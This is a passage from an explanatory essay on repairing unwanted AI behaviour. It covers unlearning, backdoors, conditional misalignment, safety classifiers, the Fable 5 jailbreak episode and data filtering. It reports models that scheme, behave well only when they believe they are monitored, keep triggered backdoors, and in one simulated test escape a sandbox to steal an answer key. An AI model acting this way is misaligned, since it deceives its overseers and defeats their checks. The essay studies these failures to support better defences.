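RMU did best when the researchers read the activations and worst when they retrained the model. A developer who relied on the activations would have chosen RMU, even though it left the most of the targeted knowledge in the model. NPO held up better under retraining, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that it changes the model more deeply. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

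Work from 2026 has improved the methods but not closed the gap. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that resists rewordings, jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack on a set of invented facts, but its performance degrades when someone retrains the model on the removed facts. Some of that loss may occur because the retraining taught the model those facts again. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports a better result on hazardous biology. Its score for unlearning quality fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 after retraining on 15 examples, and to 6.62 after three passes over 5 examples. These figures are encouraging, but Deeb and Roger's test used more than 40 times as many examples.

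Researchers have also proposed reasons why relearning is so quick. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly in any of several directions. Even a little retraining can then undo the unlearning. The suggested remedy resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the prompt. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a different explanation. Most methods separate unwanted knowledge from the rest along the main directions of variation in the activations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper's own method also makes changes along minor directions, and these largely survive retraining.

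Testing has improved more clearly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to erase toxicity instead of bypassing it. It tests the result by retraining its models separately on 10 examples of the unwanted material and on 1,000 harmless examples. If toxicity returns after training on the harmless examples, they cannot have taught it, which suggests that it was suppressed rather than removed.

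### Knowledge and willingness

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model, whereas refusal training and most other patches are meant to change what the model will do. The theatre's developer could try to remove the password from the model or train the model not to reveal it. If the password has been removed, the model may still give a wrong one, which does no harm, but a model that has only been trained not to reveal the password could still give the right one in response to a good jailbreak.

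Removing a model's knowledge and removing its willingness to misbehave also need different tests. Łucki and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which can work even when a model refuses to answer. To measure willingness, a tester has to watch what the model does when it could misbehave.

Some unwanted behaviours require almost no special knowledge. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code said that AI should enslave humans, but any model that can write a villain's speech for a novel can produce the same sentence. Developers want to keep that ability while preventing the model from saying such things in its own voice, whatever the setting. For such behaviours, a better test of a repair is whether the model slips back into the behaviour more easily than a model that never had it, either in an unusual setting or after a little training, rather than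 whether it can produce the behaviour at all.

### Fixes that held where they were tested

A repair that changes a model's willingness to misbehave may not remove the behaviour, even if the model behaves perfectly in ordinary use. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave when their instructions contained a trigger, such as a particular year. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

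Adversarial training can hide a backdoor without removing it, because it penalises only the failures it finds. Suppose a backdoored model responds to its exact trigger and also, by mistake, to some similar phrases. Adversarial training finds those phrases and penalises the bad behaviour they cause. If the search never finds the exact trigger, the model can avoid every penalty by responding only to that trigger. It then fails less often in tests, but the backdoor still works as well as before for anyone who knows the trigger.

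Backdoors are not always this durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the study with two Llama models. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimization algorithm used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had learned from written-out reasoning. That reasoning sometimes made the backdoor weaker, the opposite of the original finding. The replication also found that a backdoor could disappear early in the corrective training and come back as the same training continued, an effect called backdoor return. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly concluded that it was repaired.

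Examining a model's activations can help when nobody knows the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestion was a group of phrases about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor, so a test of the model's answers would have found nothing, but the investigator could use them to narrow the search. However, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a coherent form of misalignment that activation probes do not detect.

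A fix can also leave something like a backdoor that nobody planted. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and tried several ways of repairing or preventing the resulting misalignment. They trained some models on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful conversation. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when they were also told to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code examples, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

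The cue can be an ordinary topic of conversation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

They also corrected an earlier result. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class. But when a question mentions preparing material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gives misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. GPT-4o does so 0.3% of the time.

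The result closest to a real repair is less alarming. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned and trained them on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. With the Python instruction, the rate was ten times higher but still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. A model trained mostly on insecure code had given 25% misaligned answers with the same instruction, so the repair greatly weakened the behaviour even in the setting that brought it out most. The behaviour was still more common than in the original model, which gave no such answers.

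Larger training runs show a similar pattern. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for instance by fooling the program that checks its code. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. Anthropic gave these models safety training based on chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment then disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests on agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with software tools. *ClawSafety* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that safety in conversation does not fully carry over to models acting as agents.

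Anthropic's follow-up suggests that such a model can be hard to catch. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. It appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader to satisfy. The study didn't test a repair, but a developer who checked one only in situations without an obvious grader would probably have concluded that it worked.

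Some evidence on how far good behaviour spreads is encouraging. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks where breaking a rule earned more reward. Safety training on these tasks carried over to new tasks and scenarios, different wording and changes in the model's permissions. Violations also carried over to new tasks. Training can evidently teach a general respect for limits, but developers have to test whether it did in each case.

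### When the model suspects a test

Changing the context is less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training models against scheming, which means pretending to comply while secretly pursuing other goals. Training cut the rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in its smaller o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

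These are large reductions, but some of the models' written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes one model as reasoning that its instructions were "likely part of an alignment test". The researchers warned that such awareness could confound the results, as AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports. A simple model shows why:

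observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

Here *r* is the rate of covert actions when the model does not suspect a test, and *a* is the share of runs in which it suspects one and therefore takes no covert actions. If *r* is 13% and *a* is zero, the observed rate is 13%. If training leaves *r* at 13% but raises *a* to 97%, the observed rate falls to 0.4%. That is an extreme case, and the training may well have lowered *r* too, but we cannot tell by how much from the drop in the observed rate. Apollo described the training as insufficient for future models.

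Training may be unable to distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when observed. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for following company rules that limited how much it could help users. The model could see that it was being monitored in every rewarded session, so always following the rules earned the same reward as following them only when monitored. Before this training, the model followed the rules at most 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not. Afterwards, the gap was at least 43 points in each of three settings.

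The researchers had given the model goals and beliefs that made this outcome more likely. A comparison model without those goals and beliefs did not show this pattern in two of the three settings, so ordinary training doesn't always have this effect. But when it does, more training of the same kind will not correct it, and neither will more tests that the model recognises as tests.

### When suppression is enough

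A developer may not need to remove a behaviour if bringing it back is difficult enough. Deeb and Roger concede that removal is a stronger property than safety requires. An attacker who can only send text to a model cannot retrain it, so a fix that fails the relearning test may still protect that model. For a company that keeps its weights private, *BLADE*'s resistance to prompts matters more than its weakness under retraining. Anyone who publishes the weights has to assume that the weakness matters more, since a single person can undo the fix and share the result.

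Even when attackers cannot access the weights, suppression is enough only if the behaviour is hard to bring back by other means. Łucki and colleagues found text that, when placed before the questions, raised the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing the weights. They needed access to the model's internals to find this text, and the model's answers in conversation were often wrong, so the protection still had some value. Deeb and Roger's main objection to settling for suppression is that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

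Private weights may also be easier to change than they seem. Some developers let paying customers fine-tune their models, and Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI normally screens such training for safety but lifted the screening for their research, so whether a suppressed behaviour stays suppressed depends partly on how well the screening works.

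Each time a developer updates a model, it changes the weights, which can undo a fix even without an attacker. A company that relies on suppression therefore has to repeat its tests after each update, including tests in the settings where the behaviour used to appear.

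## Can a filter around the model serve as the patch?

A company that settles for suppression can leave the model unchanged and put the fix outside it. The theatre's developer, for example, could skip the retraining and block every reply that contains the word "marigold". This would stop the poem, the limerick and the birthday card, because a reply that gives away the password normally has to contain it, however the user asks. But the filter would also block a harmless verse about marigolds and let through a reply that disguised the password.

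A safety classifier works on the same principle, with a trained model in place of the forbidden word. It doesn't change the guarded model's weights, so a request that passes the filter gets the same answer it would have got without one. This kind of patch therefore cannot lower a model's exam scores the way some of the steering methods did. Its side effects are the harmless requests it blocks and the extra computation needed to run a second model.

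### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such filters from a constitution, which here means a list of rules in ordinary English about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block purifying restricted chemicals and allow explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic turns the rules into a filter in five steps.

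1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, and then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks.
3. A language model generates further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text.
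5. They train two classifiers on the result, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs.

Both classifiers are language models with some extra training. To change what they block, the developers rewrite a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The output classifier has the harder job, because users expect to read a reply while the model is still writing it. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises

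loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ (−ln *q*ₜ)

where *q*ₜ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct verdict on the whole reply after reading only the first *t* tokens. The next-token loss is the ordinary training loss of a language model, which Sharma and colleagues keep in the mix, with weight λ, to limit overfitting.

Many harmful and harmless replies begin alike. If one in fifty replies with a certain opening is harmful, the loss is lowest when the filter's score after that opening is 0.02. The score should then rise or fall as the text becomes more specific, and the system cuts off the reply as soon as the score passes a chosen threshold. Because a decision to stop is final, training gradually replaces the current score with the highest score so far, finishing the change three-quarters of the way through.

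An output classifier can miss a reply written in a private code, just as the theatre's filter can miss a disguised password. The input classifier covers part of this gap because its training data include requests to set up such a code.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce far more of them than correct blocks. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its developer considers three thresholds:

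| Block when the score exceeds | Dangerous requests blocked, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 30,000 |

At the middle setting, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 stops four more attacks a day but denies 25,000 more people an answer. Whether that is worth it depends on what the four attackers could do, which we can't learn by studying the classifier.

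Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals in a collection of long conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point. Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. In their experiments, larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of varying the examples generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

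For some requests, a classifier that reads only text cannot distinguish legitimate use from misuse, because a security consultant under contract and a thief may type exactly the same words. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It blocks many such requests for everyone who uses Fable 5.

### A filter built from one example

One argument for using filters as patches is that developers can update them quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, rather than keep looking for a defence that withstands everything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have this sort of method in mind when they say that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

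Peng and colleagues tested the idea against six jailbreak strategies on three models already guarded by an input classifier. They took one successful attack of each kind and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained the classifier on these together with harmless queries, and set its threshold so that it refused about as often as before.

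The attackers' success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same six strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies that the classifier had not seen. This left 0.4% of the original success rate in the first case and 6.4% in the second, about sixteen times as much. Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", but they were variants of known strategies, and the classifier had seen at least one example of every strategy in the benchmark. The 93.6% figure therefore does not show how well the filter would work against an unfamiliar jailbreak.

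Much of the classifier's effect came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the attacks' average success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With the full set of imitations, it was about 1.3%. Another type of filter blocked prompts that matched automatically written text patterns. It did well on the strategies it had seen, but lost much more of its effect than the trained classifier when the attacks changed form.

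Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. The researchers had trained the classifier partly on harmless queries from the same collection they used to count false alarms, which they acknowledge probably helped. They also warn that an attacker who knows how the system adapts might design attacks to exploit it, but they did not test this.

Rapid response is also limited because, however good the classifier is, somebody has to succeed with a jailbreak before the developer can learn from it. This is tolerable when each success does little damage, or when an attacker needs many answers over a long period and the developer can notice in time, but rapid response is a poor defence when one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

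### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues wanted a filter that would stop attacks nobody had seen yet. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, reasoning that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made a serious attempt, over an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew how the system was built. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six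 across all their reports.

Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The bug showed that the model behind the filter was still writing the answers.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts through different versions of the system, and found that nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the filters. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, and 14% after safety training. Both figures are low because many participants had softened their questions until there was little harmful left to answer. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

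The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which was too much for any company to sell it. The researchers then expanded the rules on harmless content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers, this time for chemical weapons only. They tested the new version on 5,681 automatically assembled jailbreak attempts of kinds that were missing from its training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

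These results are impressive, but they come from two different systems. The human attackers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused 44% of traffic, and nobody had tested the practical version as thoroughly. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 more refusals. The increase was also more noticeable on chemistry questions, so it mostly affected students and chemists.

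A filter that leaks can still be useful against a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. For ten steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A technique that works on one question will often work on the next, and attackers can try again, so the real protection is probably weaker. It is weaker still when the harmful task has only one step.

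Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated searches got past filters as well as trained defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that by December the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The most closely watched patch of this kind is the one Anthropic made to Fable 5, a model it released alongside Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's.

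Within days, researchers at Amazon found a series of prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), or on June 12, according to a PBS report by Sy and Hudgins.

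On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security.

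The administration's account came mainly from David Sacks, who said a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. White House officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of discussion. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never mentioned it.

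Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and reached only into the safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution. It later tested other models and says that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many of the security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted.

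Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the government seems to have been worried about what else the same technique might have drawn out of a more capable model, and the comparison is weaker evidence about that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but Amazon's report has not been published, so outsiders cannot check how extensively Amazon's researchers tested the technique.

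The demonstration code also weakens the claim that the bypass reached only routine work. In a later list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk. By that list, the filter should have blocked the code, even if any model could have written it.

Anthropic trained an improved classifier on the reported behaviour and tested it with the government. Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

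### What the 99% figure covers

The new classifier's success rate of over 99% is evidence on one of the five tests of a fix, the one about the reported failure. It may also be slight evidence on the test about rewordings, since a technique covers more than a single prompt, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of trials or say how much they varied. The announcement also does not report results for other techniques that produce the same behaviour.

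A rate of 99% also means less against a patient attacker than against a casual one. If the filter failed at random 1% of the time, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic responds that the information that still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, an attacker would gain very little from repeated attempts, and the quality of the leaked information matters more than how often it leaks.

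The new classifier flags more harmless requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The company softened the effect by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. A programmer whose request sets off a false alarm therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. Because false alarms are less disruptive this way, the company can set a lower threshold for blocking than it could if every block were a refusal.

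The evidence on attackers who know about the fix comes from sources other than the 99% figure. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards also held in independent tests that FAR.AI published in July, in which two rival models each broke for under $300. No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known when it returned. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to look for more jailbreaks and report them.

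The further-training test hardly applies, because the filter leaves the model's abilities in place and users of Mythos 5 can use them.

### Fewer false alarms in biology

The safety margin had been widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company preferred this to holding the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. In the meantime, a weaker model answered people's questions about their blood tests.

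On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced the filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same procedure Sharma and colleagues used. The developers rewrote the constitution to set out the harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on it, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model.

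The 85% drop covers all fallbacks, including those where the filter was right to block the request. Most of the drop probably comes from fewer false alarms, given how broad the first version was. But a more lenient filter would also produce fewer fallbacks, so interpreting the drop requires knowing how many dangerous requests the new filter still catches. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give a rate.

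If the check was sound, the update did more than move the threshold. A filter that sends every question about viruses to a weaker model cannot distinguish a worried parent from a weapons programme, whatever its threshold. More detailed rules gave the classifier examples of the difference, so it could let the parent's question through and still block the weapons programme's.

The update did not help professional biologists much. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, because legitimate research in these fields can look just like the dangerous kind. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company plans to verify who these users are and give them access to models with more permissive safeguards, so the decision would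 depend on who is asking rather than on the text of the request.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether one bypass justified withdrawing a model, and neither side had an agreed measure to appeal to. When Anthropic brought the model back, it proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
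- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

A fuller draft followed in July, after Fable 5's return. It adds up the scores on the four criteria and converts the total to a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

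Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same behaviour from a jailbroken model today would rate zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Applying the scale to Amazon's report would show that the disagreement is about capability gain, but wouldn't resolve it. If other models could do everything the jailbreak made possible, as Anthropic says, the capability gain is zero and so is the severity. If the technique could have unlocked abilities that only Mythos has, the gain might be large, and the other three criteria would also matter.

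Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other available tools is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. But as weaker models improve, or as their safeguards fail, less of what a leading model can do counts as a gain. If anyone can jailbreak a rival model for $300, jailbreaks of every other model that offers the same help become less severe by this measure. Each developer could then correctly rate its own failures as minor while the total help available to attackers grew.

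The same comparison makes the filter's task harder. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find the flaws that other models can find and to refuse to look for the ones that only it can find. A request to check a piece of code doesn't show which kind of flaw the code contains, and some flaws change from the second kind to the first whenever another company releases a better model. So even a classifier that made no mistakes when it was released would need regular retraining.

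In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software vulnerabilities, and covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's criteria.

A common scale would make it harder for a company and a government to misunderstand each other, as they did in June, but someone would still have to decide who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks that outsiders report, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act at all. A rule that assessors may raise a score but not lower it offers little protection if the developer chose the initial score.

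Anthropic's draft also lists reasons for raising a level. One is that a jailbreak has no quick remedy because it exploits a fundamental capability of the model. A filter could still block such a jailbreak, but it would also block much of that capability, including for people who use it in ordinary work.

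## Can a model be trained so that a behaviour can be cleanly removed?

Filters would have far less to block if developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. This is rarely possible with a finished model, because ordinary training changes whichever weights reduce the loss, whether or not that keeps one subject separable from another. Some researchers have therefore changed the training itself. Most of their methods keep unwanted knowledge out of the model or put it where the developer can delete it, but one is designed to make refusal as hard to remove as possible.

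### Leaving the knowledge out

The simplest method is to leave the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A looser version used a small classifier during the last phase of training to restore flagged documents it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters.

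The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text like the text the filter had removed. That is over ten times as much training as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. These models have little knowledge of the subject for retraining to recover, so an attacker has to teach it to them.

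That protection is limited, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing time. The fairly harmless public dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. A model with web search could find such abstracts itself, although a person using the same search tool could too.

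Developers also have to find the text they want to leave out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that the early model GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

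Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although a model that knows nothing about a danger might be expected to be worse at refusing to discuss it. But two earlier studies found that filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes left safety-trained models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

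### Learning in weights set aside for deletion

Another option is to let the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in weights that the developer plans to delete. In ordinary training, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how the loss *L* would change if that weight *w* changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some gradients, depending on the training text. In its simplest form, the rule becomes

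*w* ← *w* − η × *m* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is the size of the step and *m* is 1 if this weight may learn from this text and 0 if it may not.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, applied this to pretraining. They wanted a model without biology, so they sorted its training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights set aside for biology | All other weights |
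|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Learn | Gradients blocked |
| Labelled as other subjects | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

Switching the biology weights off for some of the training text teaches the rest of the model to work without them. Otherwise, deleting them could damage the model's other abilities.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, setting aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. After they deleted these weights, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, while one treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 50. Training with the set-aside weights took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

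Routing's advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Suppose the theatre takes the password out of its handbook but overlooks a rehearsal note that also mentions it. A model trained on the filtered data will learn the password from the note. In a routed model, the weights set aside for the costume store may already be good at predicting text like the note. If so, the loss on the note is lower and the other weights learn less from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

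The researchers saw signs of this in a model with 700 million weights, where they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the weights these tokens were routed to damaged the model's general ability, but a little more training mostly restored it. The model remained noticeably worse at predicting virology text, even when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the score.

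Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the routing. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, tried to confine the Spanish, and left 20% of it unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

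Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave each model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off, so a verified virologist could use the same model as everyone else, but with the virology module switched on. Filtering requires a separate model for each combination of subjects, so it was five times as expensive in their main comparison.

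Switching modules off worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and much better when half were missing. A model with 800 million weights and its modules off predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Less specialist knowledge remained than these figures suggest, because much of a model's success at predicting virology papers comes from its general ability to predict English.

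The separation improved with model size, but the relearning test used only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers used the same number for every model size, so it was a smaller fraction of the larger models' training data, which would make those models look more resistant to relearning. They also trained the two largest sizes only once each. It is unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

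### Confining a bad habit

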